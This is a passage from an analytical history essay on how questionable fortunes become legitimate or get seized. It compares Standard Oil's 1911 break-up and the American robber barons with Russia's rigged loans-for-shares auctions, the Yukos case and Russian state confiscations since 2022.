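Standard Oil changed its legal form several times before the federal government broke it up. In 1882 the owners of about forty companies gave their shares to a board of trustees in exchange for certificates, which put the whole business under one management. Ohio's highest court ordered the Ohio company to leave this trust in 1892. By 1899 the owners had moved everything into a New Jersey holding company, a company whose main business is owning shares in others. New Jersey had relaxed its law to allow this in 1889, under pressure from Standard Oil, according to Summers and Gordon, in *Were the Titans of the Gilded Age "Robber Barons" or "Entrepreneurial Industrialists"?*

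The government sued Standard Oil in 1906, naming Rockefeller among the defendants. A lower court ruled against the company in 1909. On 15 May 1911 the Supreme Court agreed that it had violated the Sherman Act and gave it six months to comply. It was a civil case, so nobody faced prison or a fine. The holding company had to give up its shares in 33 subsidiaries, which it distributed to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings.

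Rockefeller owned about a quarter of the holding company. Suppose it had owned just three subsidiaries, worth $100 million, $60 million and $40 million. His quarter of the $200 million total would have been worth $50 million. After the distribution he would have owned a quarter of each subsidiary, or $25 million, $15 million and $10 million, which is still $50 million. He lost only the legal power to run them as a single business.

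Rockefeller became much richer after the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911. Ron Chernow's biography *Titan* (1998) puts his fortune at about $300 million in 1911 and $900 million in 1913. Much of the rise came from growing demand for petrol as Americans bought cars. But the break-up also helped, because investors could now see what each subsidiary earned, and many were worth more than the market had guessed. Theodore Roosevelt, whose administration had brought the case, joked bitterly in 1912 that Wall Street must be praying for another dissolution.

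The Sherman Act offered few ways to reach the fortune. Prosecutors could seek fines of up to $5,000 and a year in prison, and the government could seize goods a cartel was shipping between states, but no section covered profits already paid out. Injured competitors could sue for three times their losses, if they could prove them. The most serious financial threat to the company came from the rebate law, under which a judge fined Standard's Indiana subsidiary $29 million in 1907 for accepting illegal rates. An appeals court threw out the fine, and the company won the retrial.

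This restraint can reasonably be defended, because the suit was meant to restore competition, and no court could have said how much of Rockefeller's money came from monopoly and how much from refining oil well. Still, although the court found the business illegal, the penalty applied only to its corporate structure, and Rockefeller, its largest owner, kept all his shares.

### What the heirs gained

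Rockefeller gave his son, John D. Rockefeller Jr., more than $400 million, most of it before Congress introduced a gift tax in 1924. One grandson, Nelson, was governor of New York from 1959 to 1973 and vice president from 1974 to 1977. Another, Winthrop, was governor of Arkansas, and a great-grandson, Jay, was governor of West Virginia and then a senator for thirty years.

Congress publicly tested the standing of the Rockefeller fortune in 1974, when it spent four months considering Nelson Rockefeller's nomination as vice president. Members treated the railroad contracts of 1872 as history and mostly asked what he might do with the fortune. In particular, they asked why he had given or lent about $2 million to officials and associates, including $50,000 to Henry Kissinger. Rockefeller described these as acts of friendship. The Senate confirmed him by 90 votes to 7 and the House by 287 to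 128.

Inheritance makes a fortune more widely accepted, though it does little to strengthen legal title, which in the Rockefellers' case was already sound. Most people don't blame a man for what his grandfather did, even if he lives on the proceeds. An heir can also spend his whole life in public service or the arts, without making the enemies the founder made. By the third generation, the people with a personal grievance against the founder have died.

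A fortune takes time to gain legitimacy, and a new scandal can set it back. In 1914 militiamen and guards attacked a camp of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado, where the Rockefellers controlled the main coal company. Eleven children were among the dead. Critics blamed Rockefeller Jr., who had backed the company's managers, for his own conduct and not his father's. The people who made the fortunes, and not only their heirs, could also hold office. Stanford was governor of California while his railroad was under construction, and later a senator. Philanthropy also changed how Americans saw the Rockefellers, though some churchmen called the gifts tainted money.

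### Jay Gould, rich and disliked

Of the three men who beat Vanderbilt for control of the Erie Railroad, only Gould died rich. A rival in a love affair shot and killed Fisk in 1872. Drew lost heavily to his former partners and went bankrupt in 1876. Anyone who looked only at Gould would overestimate how well the methods used at the Erie paid.

Gould also had the worst reputation of the three. In 1869 he and Fisk tried to buy up New York's gold supply and set off a financial panic. After shareholders forced him out of the Erie in 1872, the company sued him, and he settled by handing over property with a face value of about $9 million, much of it worth far less. He went on to control the Union Pacific, the Missouri Pacific and Western Union, the dominant telegraph company. When he died in 1892, he left about $72 million to his family and nothing to charity, and newspapers were savage about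 him.

None of this endangered his legal ownership of the fortune. Banks and brokers dealt with him because he had money and could move markets, and courts upheld his contracts. The later threat to the fortune came from within the family, when his children went to court over how the eldest son, George, had managed their inheritance. Some of them gained the acceptance Gould never had. His daughter Helen became an admired philanthropist, and her sister Anna married a French count and then a duke.

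A man with sound legal title to his property and willing bankers does not need to be liked, at least where politicians cannot easily take that property. Maury Klein's biography *The Life and Legend of Jay Gould* (1986) argues that Gould, later in his career, was a serious builder of railroads. If so, building useful things was not enough to make him respectable.

### The robber baron debate

Matthew Josephson wrote the classic indictment, *The Robber Barons* (1934), during the Depression. He argued that a small group of men had captured the country's railroads, resources and banks by fraud and political corruption, at the expense of workers, farmers and investors. He did not deny that they had organised production on a new scale, but he objected to who had gained control of it and how.

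Allan Nevins led the defence with a two-volume life of Rockefeller in 1940. He thought Rockefeller had brought order to a chaotic industry, and that men like him had built the economy with which America later fought two world wars. But he also criticized Rockefeller's methods, calling the railroad drawback the "cruelest and most deadly" device against competition that American industrialists had yet conceived.

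His later essay, *"A Set of Mere Money-Getters"?* (American Heritage, 1963), is weaker. It disputes Adams's claim, written late in life, that the rich businessmen he knew were dull and unrefined. Nevins cites Carnegie's literary friendships, J. P. Morgan's rare books and Henry Folger's Shakespeare collection. These examples answer the charge of vulgarity well, but they don't show that such men never bribed a senator. Nevins also points out that Gould had thrown Adams out of the presidency of the Union Pacific. That may have soured Adams on businessmen, but it can't explain his book on the Erie, published two decades earlier.

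The stronger defence concerns what the companies produced. Summers and Gordon, who present both sides of the argument for students, note in the companies' defence that the price of kerosene fell by two-thirds over the last three decades of the century. Alfred Chandler's *The Visible Hand* (1977) attributed such gains to the rise of professional managers, who kept expensive plants running at full capacity. But falling prices are not conclusive evidence for the defence, because crude oil was also getting cheaper for much of this time, and the price of kerosene might have fallen further if more refiners had competed to sell it.

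Other historians distinguish between the magnates. In *The Myth of the Robber Barons*, Burton Folsom defends those who won customers with better or cheaper products and condemns those who relied on government favours, such as the Union Pacific's promoters. Richard White is harsher about the transcontinental lines in *Railroaded* (2011). He argues that companies built many of them before there was enough traffic to support them, and that insiders grew rich even as the railroads failed.

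Which of these accounts is right affects what we can learn from the American cases about how illicit fortunes become legitimate. If Nevins is right about Standard Oil, Rockefeller's fortune came largely from selling a product people wanted, and its survival is little evidence about whether stolen money can become respectable. On Josephson's account, it is a leading example of wealth that outlasted serious wrongdoing. The truth is probably a mixture, which helped Rockefeller because nobody could separate the tainted part of his fortune from the rest.

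Crédit Mobilier is a clearer example. The promoters built a useful railroad, but their excess profits came from overcharging for it. Congress had the documents and wanted the money back, yet could not make them pay.

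## How rigged auctions made Russia's oligarchs owners of major companies

Unlike the private companies that made the American magnates rich, Russia's large companies had belonged to the Soviet state, so a businessman who wanted one in the 1990s had to get it from the government. The most notorious way was the loans-for-shares scheme of 1995–96, in which businessmen lent the government money against shares in twelve companies and then mostly kept the shares. The scheme enriched several of the oligarchs, the very rich and politically influential business owners who came to dominate Russian industry. The state made them the legal owners, but much of the public never accepted that they deserved to be.

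### From loan to ownership

In 1995 the Russian government badly needed cash. It had budgeted for about $1.9 billion from privatisation but had raised only $36 million by September (Treisman 2010, *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*). Parliament had also banned the privatisation of oil companies. Vladimir Potanin, a banker, proposed that the government borrow against its shares instead, which avoided the ban because pledging shares as collateral did not count as selling them.

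The government began by auctioning the right to lend it money. The winner made the loan and managed a block of shares in one company as security. If the government had not repaid the loan by September 1996, the lender could auction the shares and keep 30 percent of any profit. If the loan was $100 million and the shares sold for $120 million, the lender would keep $6 million of the $20 million profit and the government would get the other $14 million.

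This commission gave an honest lender a reason to seek a high price, but a lender who planned to buy the shares himself wanted a low one, because 70 cents of every extra dollar he bid would go to the state. The government did not repay the loans, and the creditors sold the shares, usually to themselves. The state had borrowed $159 million against 45 percent of the shares in the oil company Yukos, and it received only $0.8 million more when the creditor sold them.

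The first auction, for the right to lend against 40 percent of the oil company Surgutneftegaz, took place on 3 November 1995 in Surgut, a remote Siberian town. The local airport closed that day, allegedly by arrangement, which made it hard for outside bidders to fly in from Moscow. *Rosneft as a Mirror of Russia's Evolution* (Poussenkova, 2006) recounts that the state oil company Rosneft tried to bid, but the organisers refused its application on the pretext that it had filled in its bank guarantees incorrectly. Two bidders remained, and Surgutneftegaz's own pension fund won with a loan of $88.3 million. This strengthened Vladimir Bogdanov's control of the company, which he had run since Soviet times.

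### Keeping rivals out

The banks that organised the auctions often won them. Bank Menatep, headed by Mikhail Khodorkovsky, organised the auction for Yukos, and a company it backed won. That company combined the pledged shares with a second block to take 78 percent of Yukos for $309.1 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Banks Buy Control of 2 Leading Oil Firms*.

The auction for 51 percent of the oil company Sibneft had two bidders, and each side guaranteed the other's bid. Menatep, part of the losing side, guaranteed the winning bid of $100.3 million, while Stolichny Bank, part of the winning side, guaranteed the losing bid of $100.1 million. Officials turned away another bank, Inkombank, for applying 24 minutes late, though it denied breaking any rule. The Moscow Times' *Auctions End on Contentious Note* reported that foreigners were not allowed to bid. Businessman Boris Berezovsky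 was behind the winning side, and his junior partner was Roman Abramovich, who later owned Chelsea Football Club.

Inkombank and two other banks complained that the auctions for Yukos, the oil company Sidanko and the metals company Norilsk Nickel had also been rigged. Alfred Kokh, a senior privatisation official, replied that the government wanted to raise money, not to promote competition. In The Moscow Times' *Auction Chief*, he said the excluded banks had "weak nerves" and too little money to compete. The banks threatened to sue, and Kokh predicted they would lose.

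These fortunes were irregular rather than plainly illicit, because the government wrote the rules and handed over the shares. Anyone who disputed an owner's title would have to challenge a transaction the state had agreed to.

### What the shares were worth

In *Sale of the Century* (2000), Chrystia Freeland, who ran the *Financial Times* bureau in Moscow, called the companies the "crown jewels" of the Russian economy. The economist Joseph Stiglitz has argued that well-connected oligarchs got state assets for a small fraction of their value, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Economist Joseph Stiglitz and His Discontents*.

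Treisman, a political scientist, agrees that the auctions looked corrupt but thinks critics exaggerated their scale. The government had planned to include 43 companies, but managers got most of them removed from the list, and four of the remaining 16 attracted no bids. Lenders provided about $800 million against stakes in the other 12. Those stakes were worth $1.5–1.9 billion at market prices, or 8 to 10 percent of the Russian stock market. Treisman could estimate how far the price was below market value for six of the companies, five of which are in the table. The sixth was the steelmaker Novolipetsk, where a small stake went for only 2 percent less than its market value in October 1995.

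| Company | Stake | State received | Market value, October 1995 | Discount, October 1995 | Discount, August–September 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norilsk Nickel | 38% | $230.2 million | $263.6 million | 13% | 28% |
| Sibneft | 51% | $107.3 million | $128.1 million | 16% | 53% |
| Yukos | 45% | $159.8 million | $290.5 million | 45% | 46% |
| Surgutneftegaz | 40% | $88.3 million | $288.3 million | 69% | 89% |
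| LUKoil | 5% | $41.0 million | $383.0 million | 89% | 88% |

For Surgutneftegaz, the pension fund paid $200 million less than the shares' market value of $288.3 million, a discount of 69 percent. But Treisman's percentage leaves out the $227 million of the company's overdue taxes that the winner also had to pay within ten days. If the fund used its own money, it spent $315.3 million in total. Clearing the debt could have raised the company's value by up to $227 million, and the fund's 40 percent share of that would have been $90.8 million. The fund would then have paid $315.3 million for shares worth $379.1 million, a discount of only 17 percent. If the company supplied the tax money, which is quite possible when the buyer is its own pension fund, the discount was still 69 percent.

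### Whether market price is the right yardstick

Some journalists valued the oil companies by their reserves and concluded that the winners had paid a tiny fraction of what a Western company with as much oil would cost. Treisman rightly objects that this ignores the problems the buyers took on. Khodorkovsky said that Yukos had debts of $3 billion, and Potanin, who won Norilsk Nickel, put its debts at $2 billion. Both men had reason to exaggerate, but the debts were certainly huge. New owners also had to dislodge hostile managers and, in places, organised crime. Share prices already reflected such problems, so they are a better guide to the companies' value than reserves.

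Treisman also points out that governments usually sell shares below the market price. One study of ten emerging markets found an average discount of 34 percent. By that standard, the discounts for Norilsk Nickel and Sibneft were small and the one for Yukos was fairly high. This comparison is less convincing, because governments normally discount shares to attract enough buyers for a large block, while the organisers in Russia were turning buyers away.

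More than once, a bidder whom the auction's organisers had disqualified tore open his envelope to reveal an offer tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars above the winner's. The rejected bids would be the best evidence of what the shares could have fetched, but Treisman cautions that some of these bidders may not have had the money. Nobody can now check, because the organisers rejected the bids instead of asking for payment.

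Market prices also leave out the value of control, because they come from sales of small holdings, whose owners had little protection if the people running the company cheated them. A buyer of half of Sibneft could choose its managers and decide who bought its oil. That buyer would probably have been willing to pay more per share than a small investor, so Treisman's figures may understate the discount on the controlling stakes.

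The risk of annulment supports the opposite conclusion. In late 1995 many people expected the Communists to win the June 1996 presidential election and cancel the deals without compensation. Berezovsky looked for partners at Mercedes, Daewoo and New York investment banks, and found none. An associate of his later recalled that the investor George Soros had called the Sibneft stake worthless and bet a hundred to one that the Communists would win.

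The market price already reflected some danger to all shareholders from a Communist government, but shares from these auctions carried the extra risk of cancellation. If that risk was one in two, shares worth $100 million on the market were worth about $50 million to the winner of an auction. By this estimate, Potanin, Berezovsky and Khodorkovsky paid at least a fair price for their shares in Norilsk Nickel, Sibneft and Yukos, but the buyers of the LUKoil shares still got a bargain.

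That is a good explanation of why the bids were low, but only a partial defence of them. The rigging itself gave any later government a good excuse to cancel the sales, and buyers who helped rig an auction have little claim to a discount for that risk.

The defence also fails for the following summer. Boris Yeltsin won re-election in July 1996, and the government still had until September to repay. It could have redeemed its shares in the five companies in the table for about $550 million, when the market valued them at almost $2 billion. It might not have found buyers for such large blocks at that price, but it could have sold them for much less and still made money.

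Treisman doesn't know why the government gave up the shares instead of repaying the loans. He guesses that its leading figures were too busy trying to keep Yeltsin alive, since he needed heart surgery. He also notes that nobody has produced a concrete allegation of a payoff, even though two oligarchs with media empires fell out with the reformers in 1997 and attacked them relentlessly. The decision not to repay is harder to justify than the 1995 prices.

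### Why Soviet-era managers gained most

Treisman concludes that the biggest winners were the "red directors", Soviet-era managers who used the scheme to buy shares in companies they already ran. At October 1995 prices, the managers of LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz got discounts worth $542 million in total, while Khodorkovsky, Berezovsky and Potanin got discounts worth $185 million between them.

The unpaid taxes at Surgutneftegaz do not overturn this result. Even if Surgutneftegaz's discount was zero, LUKoil's alone was worth $342 million. But the comparison covers only the discount on the day of the auction, and the three outsiders also gained control of companies they had not run before, while the managers already controlled theirs. It is unclear how much of the gain at Surgutneftegaz belonged to Bogdanov personally, since the buyer was a pension fund. The Moscow Times (2013) noted that the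 company reported holding 40 percent of its own shares in 2001 but almost none by 2013, and analysts could not tell where the shares had gone. Analysts had long believed that management controlled about 90 percent of the company through affiliates.

Managers did at least as well outside the loans-for-shares scheme. The government gave away shares in the gas monopoly Gazprom in return for vouchers, the privatisation certificates it had distributed to citizens. These shares were worth $2.5 billion at October 1995 prices, and at least $1 billion of this went to Gazprom's managers and workers.

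According to Publishers Weekly's summary of *Sale of the Century*, Freeland believes the reformers who ran the scheme allied with the oligarchs because the alternative was the old Communist bureaucrats. The reformers hoped that new owners would replace managers who were running up debts and diverting assets. But at LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz, the scheme strengthened the existing managers and gave them the largest discounts.

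### Who the oligarchs were

Only a minority of Russian oligarchs made their money through loans for shares. In *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, Guriev and Rachinsky (2005) traced the ownership of about 1,700 large firms in 2003 and identified 22 dominant groups of private Russian owners, which accounted for 39 percent of the firms' sales. Only Abramovich, Khodorkovsky and Potanin fit the familiar story of bankers winning their own auctions. Two others on the list, Bogdanov and LUKoil's Vagit Alekperov, also gained shares through the scheme. Three owners of the food company Wimm-Bill-Dann, who were near the bottom of the list by size, started in 1992 by borrowing $50,000 and leasing a juice production line in a Moscow dairy. The loans-for-shares winners were mostly near the top.

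Braguinsky's *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia* (2009) covers a larger sample of 296 leading businesspeople of the 1990s, including managers of state companies. Of these, 43 percent were insiders who had held privileged positions in the Soviet system. The outsiders were younger and better educated, and a disproportionate number were Jews, whom the Soviet system had discriminated against. They tended to start in businesses that central planners had neglected. Most then built their own special relationships with the government, so their differences from the insiders mattered less over time.

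Braguinsky drew most of the sample from rankings published between 1995 and 1999, so it leaves out people whom rivals had killed or driven out of business in the gang violence of the early 1990s. The sample shows what the survivors had in common, but not how likely someone was to become one.

Braguinsky also found that the oligarchs who lost their companies under Yeltsin were mostly insiders, apparently because outsiders with better connections wanted the assets. Under Vladimir Putin, many outsiders who had been close to Yeltsin's government lost their companies and suffered further punishment.

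### How the companies performed

The legal scholars Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova called the oligarchs "crooks" who brought their "skimming talents" to the companies they acquired. Stiglitz wrote in *Globalization and Its Discontents* (2002) that the scheme left companies on the verge of bankruptcy while the oligarchs' bank accounts grew. All four accused the oligarchs of asset stripping, or taking value out of a company for themselves instead of investing in it.

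The new owners took value from other shareholders, often by issuing new shares cheaply to friendly buyers. Suppose an outsider owns 12 of a company's 100 shares, each worth $1. If the controlling owner has the company sell 200 new shares to his associates for 10 cents each, the company is worth $120 and each share 40 cents, so the outsider's holding falls from $12 to $4.80. The directors of the Erie Railroad had used much the same method against Cornelius Vanderbilt. Yukos used what Treisman calls "various tricks" to reduce the stake that an American investor, Kenneth Dart, held in its subsidiaries. Khodorkovsky said that Dart was blocking a reorganisation to force Yukos to buy him out at an inflated price. The two sides eventually settled.

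Oil production at the companies that oligarchs had acquired through loans for shares rose by 62 percent between 1999 and 2003, compared with 46 percent at LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz and 15 percent at three state oil companies. Reported profits at Yukos rose about 36-fold between 1996 and 2001, but that figure is less reliable because Russian oil companies often sold their oil cheaply to related trading firms, which kept the profit. When an owner stops doing this, reported profits jump even if the company is no better run.

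Critics and defenders were partly describing different years. Yukos cut its spending on oil exploration and production by 80 percent between 1998 and 1999, from $467 million to $92 million. LUKoil cut its spending by only 36 percent and Surgutneftegaz by 9 percent, so low oil prices alone don't explain Yukos's cut. A critic writing in 2000 had good reason to think asset strippers controlled the company. Once Khodorkovsky had secured his ownership, investing became more profitable for him than fighting other shareholders. Yukos invested $1.1 billion in the first ten months of 2003, more than any other Russian oil company.

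Guriev and Rachinsky tested the oligarchs' management more systematically by comparing about 1,000 industrial firms in the same industries and regions. They measured total factor productivity, which rises when a firm produces more from the same labour and equipment. In 2002 it grew about 8 percentage points faster at oligarchs' firms, and about 11 points faster at foreign-owned firms, than at other private Russian firms.

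They found no significant difference in earlier years, and warned that the oligarchs might have bought firms with better prospects or benefited from political connections. The comparison also includes many oligarchs who took no part in loans for shares. It is decent evidence that big Russian owners ran their firms competently by 2002, but weak evidence that rigging the auctions helped the economy. Honest auctions might have sold the firms to people who managed them equally well, and raised more money.

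### Whether good management earned the ownership

Potanin has complained that it is unfair to treat the deals as evil. "It was more complicated than that," he told the *Financial Times*, as quoted in Mining Journal's *There is a certain unfairness in treating those deals as evil*. One argument for his view is that the owners created most of the companies' later value, so the original discount hardly matters. Yukos was worth $32.8 billion at the end of 2003, while the discount on the pledged shares had been only $131 million.

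How much the owners would owe depends on how one describes the original wrong. If they only underpaid, they owed the state $131 million plus interest, or about $280 million after eight years at 10 percent. If the state still had a claim to the 45 percent of the pledged shares that nobody had paid for, its claim was worth $6.6 billion. If the rigging made the whole sale invalid, the state could claim all the pledged shares, worth $14.8 billion, but would have to return the loan. Good management greatly increases the value of the last two claims but doesn't help to choose between them.

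Oligarchs who ran their companies well deserve credit for the extra oil, which also benefited their workers and the Russian treasury. But running a company well doesn't give someone a right to own it, and hired managers do the same work for a salary. The better argument for leaving the oligarchs in place was that taking the companies back would have frightened other investors and handed the assets to officials who had managed them worse.

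Guriev and Rachinsky recognised that the oligarchs could not rely on having improved their companies to secure their ownership. Because so many Russians considered that ownership illegitimate, the oligarchs needed a way out, and the obvious one was to sell a large stake to a reputable foreign investor. The state would find it harder to expropriate a foreigner, who was more popular than an oligarch and had a government to complain on his behalf. But it was difficult to decide when to sell. Suppose an owner could get $100 million for a stake now, or $150 million next year after restructuring the company. Waiting would earn him more on average only if the chance of losing the stake in the meantime was below one in three, and making the company more valuable might increase that chance.

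Yukos had become one of Russia's best-run companies before the state broke it up, largely for political reasons. Domodedovo, one of Moscow's main airports, is a clearer test because it was never part of loans for shares. In the early 1990s a criminal group controlled the airport, which was a hub for contraband. Dmitry Kamenshchik, who had started out in freight forwarding, turned it into a major airport, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow's Domodedovo Airport Dispute Epitomizes Russian Capitalism* (2026). The state nationalised it anyway and transferred it to entities linked to Arkady Rotenberg, a longtime associate of Putin, according to Meduza's *Throughout the Putin era, the owners of Moscow's Domodedovo Airport fought off* (2026). By February 2026 Kamenshchik had lost every appeal, and Russia's Supreme Court had declined to review the case.

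## Political protection at home, and how it fails

An owner whose title is open to challenge can seek a ruler's protection. He offers campaign money, friendly news coverage or just silence about politics, and in return prosecutors don't investigate how he got his company. No court will enforce such a bargain. Russian business owners have relied on versions of it since the loans-for-shares auctions, on steadily worse terms.

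### The 1996 election

In early 1996 President Boris Yeltsin's approval ratings were in single digits, and the Communist leader, Gennady Zyuganov, led the polls. The businessmen who had made loans against shares the previous autumn stood to lose those shares if Zyuganov won. In February, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Boris Berezovsky made peace with a rival, the media owner Vladimir Gusinsky, and they agreed to back Yeltsin. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, Vladimir Potanin and several others joined them. They paid for a campaign team under Anatoly Chubais, who had run the privatisation programme. Berezovsky's and Gusinsky's television channels openly favoured Yeltsin.

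Yeltsin won the July run-off by 54 percent to 40. The lenders got their shares, and Potanin became a deputy prime minister. Gusinsky's channel, NTV, gained the right to broadcast all day on a frequency it had shared with the state.

The oligarchs often said they had saved Yeltsin. *Putin and the 'Oligarchs'* (Tompson 2005) argues that they exaggerated, because officials diverted far more state money to the campaign than the businessmen gave. Yeltsin might have won without them. He could also have broken the bargain afterwards by repaying the loans, but he was in a poor position to confront people who owned television channels.

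### The understanding of 2000

Vladimir Putin promised before his election in March 2000 that the oligarchs would cease to exist "as a class". That spring and summer, investigators went after them one by one. Prosecutors tried to overturn Potanin's purchase of Norilsk Nickel, police raided subsidiaries of the oil company TNK, and rumours spread that Vagit Alekperov of LUKoil was about to be arrested. Putin then stepped in as a protector. Soon after he met Potanin, federal prosecutors settled the Norilsk case out of court, and after he met Alekperov, the rumours stopped. Tompson calls this a "catch-and-release" campaign. Each businessman learned that he was vulnerable and that the president could save him.

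Gusinsky, who had backed Putin's opponents, got harsher treatment. Police jailed him for three days in June. In July he agreed to sell his media companies to the state-controlled gas company Gazprom, and the press minister signed an annex promising that prosecutors would drop the charges. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that the authorities had used his detention partly to force the sale.

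On 28 July Putin met 21 leading businessmen and reportedly assured them that there would be no campaign to redistribute property or overturn the privatisations of the 1990s. The businessmen left believing that they could keep their companies if they stayed out of politics. Nobody wrote this down. The official record contains only Putin's opening remarks, in which he told them that they had done much to form the state themselves and should not "blame the mirror". One official later told Tompson that the real understanding came out of private meetings with individual businessmen.

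Putin had promised very little. Earlier that month his prime minister, Mikhail Kasyanov, had said that the government would not reopen past privatisations but might cancel deals involving legal violations. Since the auctions had been rigged and most companies had avoided taxes, that exception could cover almost anyone. Tompson, who admits that he too first believed in a lasting settlement, thinks the oligarchs believed in one because they badly wanted to.

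### Khodorkovsky and the end of Yukos

Khodorkovsky, whose bank had acquired the oil company Yukos through the loans-for-shares program, ignored the supposed terms. He contradicted Putin to his face, hinted at political ambitions and financed two opposition parties, while another Yukos shareholder gave money to the Communists. He was merging Yukos with Roman Abramovich's Sibneft and planned to sell a stake to an American oil company. That sale would have made his ownership more secure, which gave the Kremlin a reason to act before it went through.

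Police arrested Khodorkovsky's partner Platon Lebedev in July 2003 and Khodorkovsky himself in October. A Moscow court convicted both of fraud and tax evasion in 2005. A second trial in 2010 added a conviction for embezzling the company's oil, and Khodorkovsky stayed in prison until Putin pardoned him in December 2013. He has always called the cases political.

The tax authorities meanwhile demanded about $28 billion from Yukos. To collect part of it, the government auctioned the company's main production unit, Yuganskneftegaz, in December 2004. A little-known company registered in the provincial city of Tver won with a bid of $9.35 billion, and the state oil company Rosneft bought the winner within days. A court declared Yukos bankrupt in 2006, Rosneft bought most of what remained, and Yukos ceased to exist in 2007.

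Tompson thinks many of the charges were probably true, but prosecutors could have brought similar ones against hundreds of companies. International judges disagreed about the state's motive. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that Russia had violated the company's rights, partly by collecting the taxes unreasonably fast, but it found no proof of a political purpose. In 2014 it awarded the shareholders €1.9 billion, but Russia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2017 that paying would violate the constitution.

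An arbitration tribunal in The Hague went much further in July 2014. It found that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, and it awarded more than $50 billion to three holding companies that had owned most of the shares. Russia argued that the owners deserved nothing because they had acquired Yukos through rigged auctions. The tribunal answered that other people had committed the alleged wrongs before the three companies owned any shares. But it reduced the damages by a quarter, from about $67 billion, because Yukos had abused tax breaks meant for poor regions.

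Russia spent the next eleven years trying to annul the awards in Dutch courts. It won in 2016, lost on appeal in 2020, and lost for good in October 2025, when the Dutch Supreme Court dismissed its last appeal. With interest, the awards had by then grown past $65 billion. Russia refuses to pay, so the shareholders must find Russian state property abroad that they can legally seize, and most state property is immune. Khodorkovsky gave up his interest in the shares years ago and says he would not benefit.

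### Why a ruler cannot bind himself

A ruler strong enough to protect an owner's property from everyone else is also strong enough to take it himself. He may sincerely promise not to, but he can't prove that he will keep his word, because nobody can punish him if he changes his mind. Economists call this a commitment problem.

Suppose an oligarch's support is worth $1 billion a year to a ruler who expects to need it for five more years. Seizing the oligarch's company would bring the ruler $4 billion, after subtracting the cost of scaring other investors. Keeping the bargain is worth $5 billion, so the ruler leaves the company alone. If he then takes control of the television channels and wins a safe majority in parliament, the oligarch's support may be worth only $200 million a year, or $1 billion over the five years. Seizing the company now pays better, even though the oligarch has kept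 his side of the bargain.

The oligarch can foresee this, so he protects himself by funding several parties, keeping friends in the ministries and looking for a foreign partner. To the ruler, these precautions look like a breach of the agreement. Tompson argues that the oligarchs could not have left politics, because official decisions affected their businesses every day and anyone who stopped lobbying would lose out to rivals who continued. They were also bad at defending one another, because when the state attacked one of them, the others could hope to pick up some of his assets.

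Doubtful origins make a fortune easier for a ruler to seize. Taking a company from someone the public considers its rightful owner gives every other owner reason to be afraid, but if the owner got it in a rigged auction, the ruler can present the case as an exception and say that honest businessmen are safe. In December 2003 Putin said that if "five, seven or ten people" had broken the law, that did not mean others had done the same.

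A ruler therefore has a reason to leave defects in owners' legal titles unfixed. Putin could have offered an amnesty, as Kazakhstan later did, but Tompson thinks the owners' weak titles gave Putin perhaps his best leverage over them. Police and officials who sold protection had a similar interest in keeping owners insecure. Formal settlements did not protect Yukos from prosecution. It had compensated the state in agreed settlements over several old disputes, including one about the fertiliser company Apatit, but prosecutors later brought criminal charges over the same matters. They did not claim that anyone had obtained the settlements by bribery.

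Tompson compares the result to sixteenth-century Russia, where the state granted land to cavalrymen for as long as they served. On this view, an oligarch keeps his company only while he is useful to the state. That can be a long time, and Potanin still controlled a large share of Norilsk Nickel two decades after Khodorkovsky's arrest. Abramovich needed protection only until 2005, when he sold Sibneft to Gazprom for about $13 billion.

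### When the protector gets weaker

Political protection can also fail because the ruler loses strength. *Elections and Property Rights* (Frye and Yakovlev 2015) measures how much owners worry about this. It uses a survey of Russian company managers that happened to be under way during the parliamentary election of 4 December 2011, and compares managers interviewed just before the election with those interviewed just after. The ruling party, United Russia, did unexpectedly badly. Its share of the vote fell from 64 percent in 2007 to 49 percent, despite large-scale fraud.

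After the vote, the average manager felt about as secure as before. But managers whose firms sold to the state, received state aid or provided public services on its behalf thought a hostile takeover much more likely. In Russia, such a takeover often means that a rival seizes a firm with the help of corrupt officials. Among firms that provided public services, the share of managers who considered a takeover "very likely" was more than 20 percentage points higher than before the vote.

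Firms with few ties to the state had little protection to lose. The comparison assumes that the two groups of managers were otherwise alike, and it measures fear of takeovers rather than actual takeovers. The effect is still striking, because United Russia stayed in government and Putin was still expected to return as president.

### Confiscations since 2022

After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian state began to seize companies on a much larger scale. By late 2026 these seizures had affected hundreds of companies worth more than 7 trillion roubles (about $84 billion), according to NV's *No one is safe*. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *In russia, the Scale of Nationalization in 2025 Broke All Records* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.3 trillion by the end of 2025, although a Ukrainian agency has no obvious reason to understate it. Russia keeps no central register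 of seized assets, and courts hear some cases behind closed doors.

The most consistent series comes from NSP, a Russian law firm that counts court cases. The Moscow Times' *Власти изъяли у собственников и национализировали компании еще на триллион рублей* (2026) reported the firm's latest figures.

| | 2024 | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption claims that courts heard | 13 | 45 | 54 |
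| Assets taken through those claims | 155 billion roubles | almost 1.2 trillion | about 745 billion |
| All assets taken | Not given | 3.1 trillion | 980 billion |

The total has fallen from about 2 trillion roubles in the same months of 2025. Roman Makarov, a partner at NSP, explained that the state had already taken many of the large companies, and that prosecutors were moving on to former officials, whatever their wealth, and people connected with them.

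Vadim Moshkovich, a former senator, founded Rusagro, one of Russia's largest farming companies. He was among the businessmen who met Putin in the Kremlin on the day of the invasion. Police arrested him in March 2025 in a fraud and bribery case, and he has denied wrongdoing. In May 2026, a Moscow court ordered Rusagro nationalised. The Interior Ministry valued the confiscated assets at 550 billion roubles, or $7.6 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026). If NSP used the same valuation, this case accounts for more than half of its total for 2026.

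Konstantin Strukov, a gold-mining billionaire and regional politician, had received a state medal from Putin. In 2025 prosecutors accused him of using his political position to build his business. A court transferred his company, Yuzhuralzoloto, to the state eight days after prosecutors filed the claim, according to *Putin's elite divides the spoils in Russia*, a study by the Polish research institute OSW.

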